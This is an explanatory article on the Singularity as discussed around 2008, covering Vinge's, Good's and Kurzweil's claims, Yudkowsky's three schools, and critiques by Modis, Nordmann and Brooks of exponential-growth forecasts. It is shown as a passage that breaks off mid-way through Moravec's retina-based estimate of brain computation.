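# The Singularity in late-2000s futurism: Kurzweil's predictions and the roboticists who doubted them

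## What "the Singularity" meant around 2008

The Singularity is a predicted period in which intelligence greater than human intelligence would drive change so fast and so deep that nobody living before it could foresee the outcome. Around 2008, people who expected it usually dated it between 2030 and 2045. Its best-known advocate was Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who had built a reading machine for blind people and worked on speech recognition before he became known as a forecaster. The name came from Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good had contributed the idea of a machine that designs better machines, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. People used "the Singularity" to refer to all three men's claims, even though the claims were different.

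### From mathematics to history

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name of the predicted event to this sense. For example, the function 1/(T − t), where t is the date and T is a fixed year, grows without bound as t approaches T and has no value at T. An exponential such as 2^t has no such point, because although it doubles in every unit of time, it is finite at every date.

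The difference matters because Kurzweil's forecasts rest on exponentials. In a passage that the blog Isegoria reposted, he granted that exponential growth is smooth and its values stay finite, though he thought it became explosive past what he called the knee of the curve. His curves therefore have no mathematical singularity, and anyone using them to date the Singularity must first decide how much growth is enough.

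Physicists also use "singularity" for the centre of a black hole. The Long Now Foundation, an organisation that promotes long-term thinking, distinguishes the event horizon, where light and everything else vanishes from our universe, from the singularity inside it, where, in Stephen Hawking's words, the laws of science and our ability to predict the future "would break down". Writers on the future used both ideas, often without saying which one they meant.

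The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply the word "singularity" to human history. In 1958, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about ever faster technical progress, which appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge later quoted this passage, but he thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, not the creation of superhuman minds.

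Vinge first used the term on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference in 1982, and put it into print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In the *Omni* passage, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces in its entry for *Singularity*, he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was partly complaining about the difficulty this caused science-fiction writers. To set a believable story more than a century ahead, he remarked, a writer needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough that the world stayed intelligible. Twelve years later, in a *Wired* interview that Elon University keeps in its collection of predictions, he gave the same reason for the name, that things beyond that point are completely unknowable.

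### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vinge (1993) set off the later movement with *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium that March. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He knew that enthusiasts had already spent thirty years promising thinking machines within the next thirty, so he gave a specific range, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

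He expected a sharp break because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems no faster than natural selection works, because a new trait is tested only by whether the animals that have it survive. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" trials in their heads. A mind that ran such trials much faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left the animals. Such a mind could also work on making minds, so still more intelligent successors would follow at shorter intervals. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, might arrive within a century.

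Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind running very fast, and he thought most speculation about superintelligence considered only this kind. Strong superhumanity is qualitatively different from human thought. To illustrate the difference, he suggested that a dog's mind, however fast it ran, would probably not reach a single human insight in a thousand years of thinking. The distinction affects how much of the future is hidden, because people could in principle check the reasoning of a merely fast mind, given enough time, but might never be able to follow a strongly superhuman one.

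Vinge was less certain than his opening lines suggest. Some researchers suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than the usual estimates allowed, which would mean the computers of the early 1990s might be ten billion times less powerful than a brain. If these researchers were right, Vinge wrote, the Singularity might never come. In that case, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work it required, and the world would have very powerful machines in which nothing ever "woke up". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing", though he still thought it the most likely future if there was no catastrophe. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* includes a 2007 talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?".

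He listed human extinction among the possible results of the Singularity. He also thought laws against the research would fail, because whoever broke them would gain an economic and military advantage.

### Kurzweil's timetable

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) gave the idea its largest audience and its most detailed schedule. Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. This definition, which a UC Riverside page reproduces, does not mention machines. He uses "singularitarian" for anyone who understands the Singularity and has thought through what it means for his or her own life.

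For his schedule, Kurzweil measured brains and computers in calculations per second (cps). He estimated that matching the function of the whole brain would require about 10^16 (ten quadrillion) cps. Most of the dates below come from the questions and answers he wrote to accompany his book *The Singularity Is Near*. There he dated human-level AI no more precisely than "by the end of the 2020s", but he has since repeatedly given the year as 2029.

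| Date | What Kurzweil expected |
|---|---|
| About 2010 | Supercomputers reach 10^16 cps |
| 2020 | About $1,000 buys 10^16 cps |
| Mid-2020s | Researchers have effective models of every region of the brain |
| 2029 | Hardware and software together produce human-level AI |
| 2030 | $1,000 buys about a thousand times the computing power of a brain |
| 2030s | The machine part of people's intelligence outweighs the biological part |
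| 2045 | The Singularity |

Kurzweil put sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity, two milestones that readers sometimes confuse. According to AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, he ruled out the early 2030s for the Singularity because human intelligence would not yet have expanded enough. He expected that by the mid-2040s the computing capacity the world produced in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he was writing, a change he judged profound enough to deserve the name.

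Kurzweil arrived at 2045 by picking a level on a rising curve, and he was not consistent about what the curve measures. In a radio interview with WNYC Studios, he applied the billionfold increase to the combined intelligence of people and machines, not to one year's production. The publisher's description of his later sequel keeps the year 2045 but gives a millionfold increase in people's intelligence. At Kurzweil's own rate of one doubling a year, the thousandfold difference between those figures takes ten years, so the date is much less precise than it looks.

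Kurzweil also predicted that people would change along with their machines. He expected nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, to enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to outside computing. The biological part of a person's thinking would stay at a fixed capacity while the machine part doubled every year, and after a few years the machine part would do most of the thinking. When Bart (2009), a blogger, asked him for a short definition of the Singularity, Kurzweil replied that change would become so fast that "you will not be able to follow it unless you merge" with the technology.

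### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), grew annoyed at hearing these ideas "mashed up into Singularity paste". He sorted them into three schools in an essay that the institute first posted on 30 September 2007, according to MIRI (2007). Yudkowsky (2007) gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim that goes well beyond it.

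Accelerating Change is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological advances help produce further advances, so progress speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its stronger claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when future inventions, including AI, will arrive.

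Vinge represents the Event Horizon view. Its core claim is that all progress so far has come from human brains, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything in the past. The strong claim adds that the world after the first superhuman mind is absolutely unpredictable, because nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do without being at least as smart. Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where it would move, a person would have to play chess at its level.

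The Intelligence Explosion is Good's idea, and Yudkowsky counted himself among its advocates. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that if each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, the process runs away like a nuclear chain reaction and reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits. The growth need not follow a smooth exponential.

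Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Suppose someone extends today's rate of progress in computer chips through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and on to the year 2099. This contradicts the Event Horizon, because it predicts what minds that no human can outguess will do. It also contradicts the Intelligence Explosion, because the engineers who set today's rate think at the speed of neurons, and minds that ran on transistors would work much faster. Yudkowsky left readers to infer that these two claims also conflict with each other. Predicting that a runaway process will end in superintelligence near the physical limits means predicting what happens beyond the horizon.

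The named advocates also made claims that belonged to other schools. Vinge called the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the Singularity, which is Good's claim, and *Time* magazine was nearly right when it described him as having attached a word from astrophysics to Good's scenario. He also speculated that superhuman minds would merge, divide and share parts of themselves, which sits uneasily with the idea that the future after the Singularity is unknowable. Kurzweil drew on all three schools within a few paragraphs. He described machines with access to their own design improving themselves in an ever faster cycle, and he compared the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole. He then argued that we can still draw conclusions about what lies beyond it, as physicists do about the inside of black holes without having been there.

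That reply works against the strong form of the Event Horizon, but it does not resolve the other conflict Yudkowsky identified. If machines start to redesign themselves around 2029 and the redesign speeds up, it is hard to see why progress over the next sixteen years should stay on the curve that human engineers produced. Either the feedback is too weak to cause Good's intelligence explosion, or it is strong enough that 2045 is too late a date for the Singularity.

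By early 2009 even sympathisers were complaining about how the word was used. Michael Anissimov, a writer in the transhumanist movement, which favours using technology to overcome human biological limits, repeated the point about the three schools, and Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism* reported that the word had consequently lost any useful meaning. Yudkowsky had also named a fourth usage, "apocalyptism", for the vague impression, picked up from a blog post about a newspaper article, that some crazy nerds expected something huge.

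### Vinge's five routes

In June 2008, Vinge returned to the subject in an essay for *The Singularity*, a special report of *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers. The report also included essays by Zorpette and Horgan (2008). Vinge stood by his earlier claim that, barring a catastrophe, he would be surprised if the Singularity had not happened by 2030. Vinge (2010) kept to the same timeframe.

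He expected the Singularity to come through some combination of five routes. In the AI scenario, researchers create superhuman artificial intelligence in computers. In intelligence amplification (IA), people become superhuman through closer links with their computers. He thought this goal was near, and imagined a head-up display that laid search results and mathematical models over whatever the wearer was looking at. In the biomedical scenario, people improve how the brain works directly, for instance with drugs. In the Internet scenario, humanity together with its networks and databases becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. In the scenario he called Digital Gaia, the network of microprocessors embedded in everyday objects becomes the superhuman being.

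Only Digital Gaia was new. The other four had appeared in the 1993 essay, where Vinge guessed that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building minds from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans.

The routes differ in how easily people could tell that the Singularity had happened. Vinge conceded that the Internet scenario leaves the most room for argument, because there might be no explicit evidence of a superhuman player, while a world whose objects had woken up would be too strange to deny. The breadth of the list also helped him answer Rodney Brooks, the roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who became the most prominent sceptic in the field. Brooks had suggested that computation may be the wrong metaphor for what brains do. Vinge replied that this could be a showstopper, but that research that might lead to the Singularity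 covers much more than formal computation. Such a broad list is hard to refute. It also makes Vinge's prediction for 2030 less exacting than Kurzweil's for 2029, because Kurzweil had committed himself to a machine with human abilities, while Vinge's prediction could in principle come true without one.

### Where people argued about it

From 2006 to 2012 Yudkowsky's institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Not all participants believed in the Singularity. In his contribution to the *IEEE Spectrum* report, Brooks recalled asking Peter Norvig of Google at the 2007 Summit whether the company had noticed any unexpected emergent properties in its huge network of servers. Norvig told him it had not. *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* (KurzweilAI, 2008) announced that the October 2008 Summit in San Jose would feature Kurzweil and Vinge,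 but also the roboticists Ruzena Bajcsy and Cynthia Breazeal and the science journalist John Horgan, who had called the Singularity a religious vision a few months before. Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, was to give a keynote. He thought the gap between humans and machines would close by 2050.

In early 2009 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize competitions, announced Singularity University. It had no accreditation and awarded no ordinary degrees. It mainly offered a ten-week programme for graduates and shorter courses for executives, on using fast-improving technologies to address large social problems. Bart asked Kurzweil whether exponential trends needed a university to help them along if they were as reliable as he claimed. Kurzweil answered that the growth would continue "inexorably" but that technology had always been a double-edged sword, so the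 school's job was to teach people how to use it.

Engineers mostly encountered the Singularity through the press, often in a version that included personal immortality. *Waiting for the Rapture*, editor Glenn Zorpette's introduction to IEEE Spectrum's 2008 report, described singularitarians as people who hope to escape death by uploading their consciousness into computers, hence the nickname "rapture of the geeks". Zorpette acknowledged that some versions don't include immortality. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) described the Singularity as the result of assuming that technology grows exponentially and following that assumption as far as it leads.

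### The steps the prediction needs

Nordmann's recipe leaves out most of the work. Kurzweil's own argument passes through several separate claims, and his book takes them up roughly in this order:

1. Information technology keeps improving exponentially for decades. Critics answer that growth of this kind levels off when it runs into physical or economic limits.
2. That growth delivers computers as powerful as a human brain at an ordinary price. The quarrel here is over how much computing a brain does.
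3. Researchers learn enough from the brain to write software with human abilities. Neuroscientists doubted that better scans would bring understanding at the same pace, and roboticists pointed to things that small children do easily and machines could not do at all.
4. Computation is enough for a mind. If a mind also needs a living body, or some physical process that no program reproduces, then fast hardware and good brain scans will not produce one.
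5. Machines at the human level redesign themselves in ever shorter cycles. Many engineers who accepted human-level AI expected slow, generation-by-generation improvement instead.
6. People merge with the machines, which takes nanobots or something equally intimate.

A sound objection to one of these claims can still leave a version of the Singularity intact. Good's argument requires a machine that can design better machines, whether its builders copied a brain or used another method. If brain scanning stalls, Kurzweil loses his explanation of how human-level AI would arrive by 2029, but the date could still be right. A world without nanobots could still have an intelligence explosion, but one that people did not take part in. Doubts about machine consciousness do the most damage to the hope of uploading, since a machine that felt nothing might still be a better inventor than everyone alive.

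## The argument from exponential growth

Kurzweil's case starts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that evolution and technology speed up exponentially because each stage builds the tools of the next. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) set out this argument four years before his book. In *Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011), he complained that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had cited only the essay and ignored the arguments in the book. The essay is still useful for understanding the law because it states Kurzweil's assumptions as equations.

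### The feedback claim

Kurzweil thinks that most forecasters take what he calls the intuitive linear view, assuming that the next fifty years will bring change at about the pace of the last few years. The mistake is easy to make from experience because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns combines two feedback loops. In the first, the methods that one stage of evolution produces help create the next stage. For example, DNA gave living things a way to record the results of evolutionary experiments, and engineers now use computers to design better computers. This loop makes progress exponential. In the second, people put more resources into a process as it becomes more cost-effective. The growth rate then rises too, and Kurzweil calls the result double-exponential growth.

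Kurzweil accepted that any one method improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off as it nears its limits, so a graph of its progress looks like a stretched S. But he held that a new method, or paradigm, takes over when the old one is exhausted, and that the S-curves join into a continuing exponential. Critics compared technology to rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. He answered that technology draws on resources with no such near limit, namely its own improving tools and the variety of human ingenuity and market conditions. He thought the physical limits of matter and energy would not become an issue for a couple of centuries.

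### Five technologies on one curve

Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers from the whole of the twentieth century. It shows price-performance, meaning how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, after adjusting for inflation. The machines use five successive technologies:

- electromechanical calculators, such as those that processed the 1890 US census
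- relay machines, such as the one Kurzweil credits to Alan Turing for breaking German codes
- vacuum-tube computers, such as the one CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election
- computers built from separate transistors, which the first space launches used
- integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip

Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. Kurzweil's plot of computing machines curved upwards even on that scale. He found that their price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000.

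Moore's law covers only the last of the five technologies. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and dw2's *anticipating the singularity* (2008) quotes his prediction of 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. Kurzweil returned to a one-year doubling time by counting speed as well as the number of transistors. Smaller transistors also switched faster, so after two years a chip had twice as many transistors, each running twice as fast, and could do four times the work.

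Industry planning can't explain all of the growth on the chart. Randy Isaac, the head of basic science at IBM, suggested that Moore's law might be only a set of expectations and goals that the industry had adopted. Nordmann made a similar point in 2008, arguing that the law predicted chip development so well partly because manufacturers used it as a road map and spent heavily to keep to it. Such planning may explain why the curve was so smooth after 1970, but price-performance had already been rising for eighty years, and no road map connected the census machines of 1890 to the vacuum-tube computers of 1950.

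Four successful handovers from one computing technology to the next are a small sample, and Kurzweil knew of them only because they had succeeded. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019 and a sixth technology, three-dimensional circuits, to take over. He favored carbon nanotubes, and estimated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain.

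### The equations

The essay's mathematical supplement uses three quantities. V is computing power per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. The first version of the model makes two assumptions, in which C1 and C2 are constants:

V = C1 × W

W = C2 × ∫ V dt

The first equation makes price-performance proportional to knowledge. The second makes knowledge accumulate at a rate proportional to price-performance, because better computers help engineers learn faster. Together they imply that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to how much of it there already is (dW/dt = C1 × C2 × W). Anything that grows this way grows exponentially, so price-performance does too:

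V = Ca × Cb^(Cc × t)

Kurzweil considered the first assumption conservative, because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. But W grows exponentially only if its growth rate is exactly proportional to W. If each discovery makes the next one harder, so that the growth rate is proportional to the square root of W, then W rises only as the square of time. If the rate is proportional to W squared, W reaches infinity at a finite date, like the function 1/(T − t). Only data can show whether feedback in computing has the strength that exponential growth requires.

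The second version adds N, the amount of money people spend on computing, and assumes that N grows exponentially at its own rate:

N = C4^(C5 × t)

W = C2 × ∫ (N × V) dt

Knowledge (W) now grows at the rate C1 × C2 × N × W. Because spending (N) rises exponentially, so does the growth rate of W, and the solution is a double exponential, V = A × e^(B × e^(nt)), where n is the growth rate of spending.

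The essay prints a different result, V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t). Multiplying the exponents gives Cb to the power of a constant times t², which grows faster than an exponential but more slowly than a double exponential. This slip doesn't affect the forecasts, because Kurzweil made them with a separate formula that he had fitted to the twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

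The formula gives these values, with the doubling time it implies at each date:

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 14 months |
| 2008 | 3 × 10^11 | 13 months |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 8 months |

The second version assumes much more than the first. Spending has to keep growing exponentially, and doubling it has to double the learning. If spending levels off, N becomes a constant and the model reduces to ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil also switched from counting conventional calculations to counting, from 2000 onwards, the simple ones that neural networks use, which he estimated cost at most a hundredth as much. At the 2001 rate of growth, that change alone was equivalent to about six years of progress.

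### Twenty thousand years of progress

The essay's best-known estimate is that the world will make about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the rate of progress around 2000. Justin Rattner of Intel repeated the estimate to an audience of engineers in August 2008, saying that the next hundred years would be more like 20,000.

The number comes from one assumption, that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Kurzweil's figures fit a calculation that counts each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade then contributes 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second 10 × 4 = 40, and the tenth 10 × 1,024 = 10,240. The total is

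10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

The same method reproduces his claim that a century of progress would take only 25 calendar years, with 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the first half of the third. But the rate would not jump at the start of each decade. If it rises smoothly, the century brings about 14,800 years of progress, and the first 100 years of progress take 30 calendar years. Counting each decade at its starting rate gives a total of 10,230 years for the century. The choice of method can halve the total, though any of these totals would be extraordinary if the assumption were true.

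The assumption is the weak point because Kurzweil measures the rate of progress by how often paradigm shifts occur but gives no procedure for deciding what counts as one. People can still compare his figures with experience. He estimated that the whole twentieth century contained only about 25 years of progress at the rate of 2000. By his figures, the years from 2000 to 2025 should have brought a hundred years of progress at that rate, or four times as much as the twentieth century. Even someone who thinks recent AI is the most important invention in decades would struggle to find four times the combined effect of electrification, aviation, antibiotics, nuclear weapons and the computer.

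### Whether life has been speeding up

Nordmann attacked this part of the argument in 2008 by comparing his own life with his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. In 1924 she became one of the first people in her neighbourhood to own a car. Over her lifetime, child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann, born in 1956, granted that computing and the contraceptive pill had changed a great deal, but he saw no acceleration outside computing and said that bio- and nanotechnology had not yet affected his life.

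Readers of the magazine's website objected that Nordmann had chosen his inventions selectively. One reader at first shared Nordmann's impression, but changed his mind after listing what had appeared since about 1957, from pacemakers and container shipping to satellite navigation and email. Lists like these can't settle the matter, because there is no agreed way to weigh text messaging against antibiotics. Child mortality is better evidence because it measures an effect on people's lives, and it improved enormously before the microchip existed. This makes it hard to argue that technology in general has been transforming life at an ever faster rate.

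Nordmann also thought that believers had misread the charts. One was a graph of productivity since the dawn of humanity, which stays nearly flat until about 1750 and then rises steeply. In his view, it shows the spread of capitalism, an economic system built on growth, and growth from new markets and a finer division of labour is not the same as technological progress. This is a fair objection to any chart of output or income, but it doesn't apply to the chart of 49 computers, which shows how much computing power a fixed sum bought and would look much the same if the economy had stood still.

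Nordmann made a stronger argument when he accused believers of applying Moore's law to fields where nothing supports it. In 2002 a person could send a computer two bits a minute through a brain-machine interface, and by 2006 the rate was 40 bits a minute, or about five letters. Enthusiasts extended the trend and concluded that such communication would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that the user has to concentrate hard to send each bit. Removing that effort would require knowing far more about how particular thoughts correspond to processes in the brain, which faster chips don't provide.

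Wood (2008), who attended the 2008 Singularity Summit, reports in *The Singularity will go mainstream* that John Horgan listed nuclear fusion, the fight against infectious disease, the war on cancer, gene therapy and the treatment of mental illness as stalled fields. Kurzweil agreed that not every technology progresses exponentially, but argued that fields do so once they become information sciences, and that medicine was becoming one. He also showed his charts again with data up to 2007, whereas the versions in his book had tended to stop around 2002.

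This reply makes a much narrower claim than Kurzweil made in 2001, when he wrote that the law applied to "all of technology", while adding that information technologies allowed the most precise measurements. If the law holds only for fields that have become information sciences, someone has to identify those fields in advance. Otherwise, any failure can be explained by saying that the field has not become one yet. Gene sequencing shows that becoming an information science may guarantee little. Reading DNA became exponentially cheaper, but a doctor also needs to know what the sequence means and how to treat the patient. Nordmann made the same point about chips that run many tests on a drop of blood, arguing that doctors already had more measurements than they could use.

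### A chart of everything since the Big Bang

Kurzweil's book relies on a chart called "Countdown to Singularity" for its claim that acceleration is universal. The chart plots turning points in biological and human history. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line across billions of years, and the gaps between events shrink towards the present.

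In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on The Technium, Kevin Kelly argues that such a chart would look the same from any date. Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before the present. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended it and found that it put the Singularity in his own day. Kelly adds that Benjamin Franklin could have made the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the Singularity was due then.

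Suppose a historian picks one event from ten years ago, one from a hundred, one from a thousand and one from ten thousand. The gaps between them are 90, 900 and 9,000 years, each nine-tenths of the age of the earlier event. On Kurzweil's axes these points form a straight line, whatever the events were. Anyone who remembers recent history in more detail than ancient history will pick events that form a roughly straight line too.

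Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, conceded the main point. He called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because a straight line can be extended into the future only when the time axis is linear, and then only if new technologies are available to sustain the trend. He wrote that the milestone chart was meant to show only that paradigm shifts had accelerated. His example of growth with practical consequences was computer networks. He wrote that only a few thousand scientists cared when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, but that growth from 10 million to 80 million, on the same curve, changed the world.

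By Kurzweil's own account, then, the milestones can't date the Singularity. Whether they show acceleration at all depends on who chose them. The physicist Theodore Modis, who collected the data, described in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) how he had gathered fourteen lists of milestones. One came without dates, so he added them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only one list, the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", covered the whole period with dates. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth list, an average that Modis had made from thirteen of the others, and claimed support from fifteen independent sources.

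In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) explained how he had turned the lists into a measure of change. He grouped their 302 entries by date into 28 milestones. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all 28 were about equally important. The change each one introduced is then a constant divided by the gap that follows it. On this measure, shorter gaps mean faster change by definition, and the arrival of the Internet around 1995 ranks equally with the origin of life.

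Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-shaped curve to the result. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. The S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported that none of the exponential's milestones due by then had appeared. He suggested that the S-curve's milestone around 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The missing milestones count against the exponential, but Modis was judging his own forecasts, and someone else might have counted the rise of machine learning in the 2010s as a milestone.

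In an afterthought to the 2012 chapter, Modis himself wondered whether there had been any acceleration at all. Someone had told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He doubted that people a thousand years from now would remember either. If events seem less important the older they get, he wrote, that alone would produce the exponential pattern.

### S-curves inside S-curves

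Modis's larger objection is that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever. He held that natural growth follows the logistic function, in which growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to the room that remains:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t0)))

M is the ceiling, t0 the midpoint and α the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the logistic curve is almost identical to an exponential. When growth has reached 13 percent of the ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15 percent higher, and at the midpoint it is twice as high. Data from the early part of a logistic curve therefore fit both curves well.

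Kurzweil could reply that technologies form a chain, with a new S-curve beginning where the old one ends. Modis answered that the chain itself follows a larger S-curve. He cited the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries, and the building of Italy's railways, which came in three waves. In his model, the small S-curves last longest near the middle of the large one and get shorter towards the end. Modis concluded that when products replace one another three times as fast as they used to, the technology behind them may be 87 percent exhausted. Kurzweil would take the same faster turnover as a sign of acceleration.

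Modis also criticized how Kurzweil fitted his curves. Kurzweil printed a correlation coefficient beside each one, but a high value doesn't prove a good fit, because even a steep line and an almost flat line correlate perfectly with each other. Using a test that measures how far the data lie from the curve, Modis found that a logistic fitted US economic output about three times better than the exponential in Kurzweil's book. He also doubted the double exponential, which appeared when Kurzweil divided rising performance by falling price. If both follow S-curves, their ratio could grow more slowly than even a simple exponential.

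These criticisms are sound, but Modis's own forecasts are weaker. He argued that Kurzweil's "knee", where growth starts to have serious effects, comes at around a tenth of the final ceiling. Since Kurzweil believed that technology was near its knee, this rule left room for at most about a fourteenfold increase. In 2006, using a looser limit of a hundredfold, Modis had allowed Kurzweil's curve to run until 2045 and still concluded that computers would never exceed about 10^25 operations per second, while Kurzweil expected 10^50 and beyond. But Modis had also shown that an exponential has no knee, because where the knee appears depends on the scale of the graph. His rule also fails on the history of computing. Computers were already breaking codes and forecasting elections by the early 1950s, and by Kurzweil's formula their price-performance rose more than a billionfold between then and 2000.

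Estimating the ceiling from early data is also less reliable than Modis's argument requires. The logistic curve he fitted to world population in the twentieth century levels off at about 9 billion. When he fitted the same function to population since the time of Christ, the ceiling was almost 200 times higher, at 1,750 billion around the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 percent either way. Growth in computing must end at some point, as Kurzweil agreed, but fitting an S-curve during the rise can't establish whether that end is a decade or a century away.

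### Moore's law in 2008 and since

At the October 2008 Summit, Intel's technology chief, Rattner, gave a talk called "Countdown to Singularity". Wood reported that he described a series of advances likely to keep Moore's law going until at least 2020, and listed ideas for extending it further. Rattner was therefore slightly more optimistic about Moore's law than Kurzweil, who had expected it to be over by 2019. Rattner was well placed to know what was in Intel's laboratories, but Intel also had an interest in customers believing him. Vinge, who spoke the same day, rejected extrapolating from past trends. "Classic trendline analysis is seriously doomed," he told the audience, and he recommended planning around scenarios.

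The predicted end of Moore's law had kept moving. Modis noted in 2006 that Moore expected at least five more generations of chips, and in 2012 that Moore expected three. Manufacturers continued shrinking transistors into the 2020s. Kurzweil had also reasoned in 2001 that smaller transistors would run faster, but processor speeds stopped climbing in the mid-2000s because faster chips became too hot. Designers turned to doing more calculations at once, above all in graphics processors, which AI developers adopted for neural networks. Three-dimensional nanotube computers did not replace conventional chips.

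Kurzweil's formula predicts that $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second in 2026, some 350,000 times as many as in 2008. A rough comparison is Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999. By Nvidia's specifications, it performs about 10^14 standard 32-bit operations per second, or about 5 × 10^13 per $1,000. The formula predicts 5 × 10^16 for 2025, a thousand times more. Kurzweil had said that he would count simpler neural-network calculations, and Nvidia advertises about 3.4 × 10^15 operations per second for the same card using very low-precision arithmetic. That reduces the shortfall to a factor of about 30, and adjusting for inflation since 2001 would roughly halve either gap. Because the predicted curve is so steep, progress is only about four years behind it by the low-precision measure and eight or nine by the 32-bit measure. Price-performance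 has kept growing exponentially, but without the increase in the growth rate that Kurzweil projected.

The computation used to train AI systems has grown much faster than Kurzweil's curve. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the amount used for leading models had multiplied by four or five every year since 2010, while Kurzweil's formula implies a little more than a doubling each year. Modis had expected people to stop wanting more computing power, as they had stopped wanting thinner pocket calculators. But developers increased this total largely by buying more chips and running them for longer. In Kurzweil's equations, the growth came more from N, the money spent, than from V, the computation each dollar buys. Spending can't outgrow the economy indefinitely.

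## From computing power to a copied brain

Using a price-performance curve to predict when human-level AI will arrive also requires an estimate of how much computing a brain does. The two best-known estimates around 2008 came from Kurzweil and from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who expected machines to overtake people. Their estimates differed by a factor of a hundred or more, but their predicted dates for brain-equivalent hardware at a consumer price were within about ten years of each other.

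### Moravec's retina

Moravec had spent decades writing vision programs for robots, and the retina does similar work. Neuroscientists also understand it better than most of the nervous system. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) he used it to convert nerve tissue into computing power:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each one reports edges or motion in its own small patch of the image about ten times a second, so the retina makes 10^7 detections per second.
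2. An efficient robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^7 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second. Moravec counted in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), which makes this 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If all of it does as much computing for its size, the total is 10^9 × 10^5 = 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

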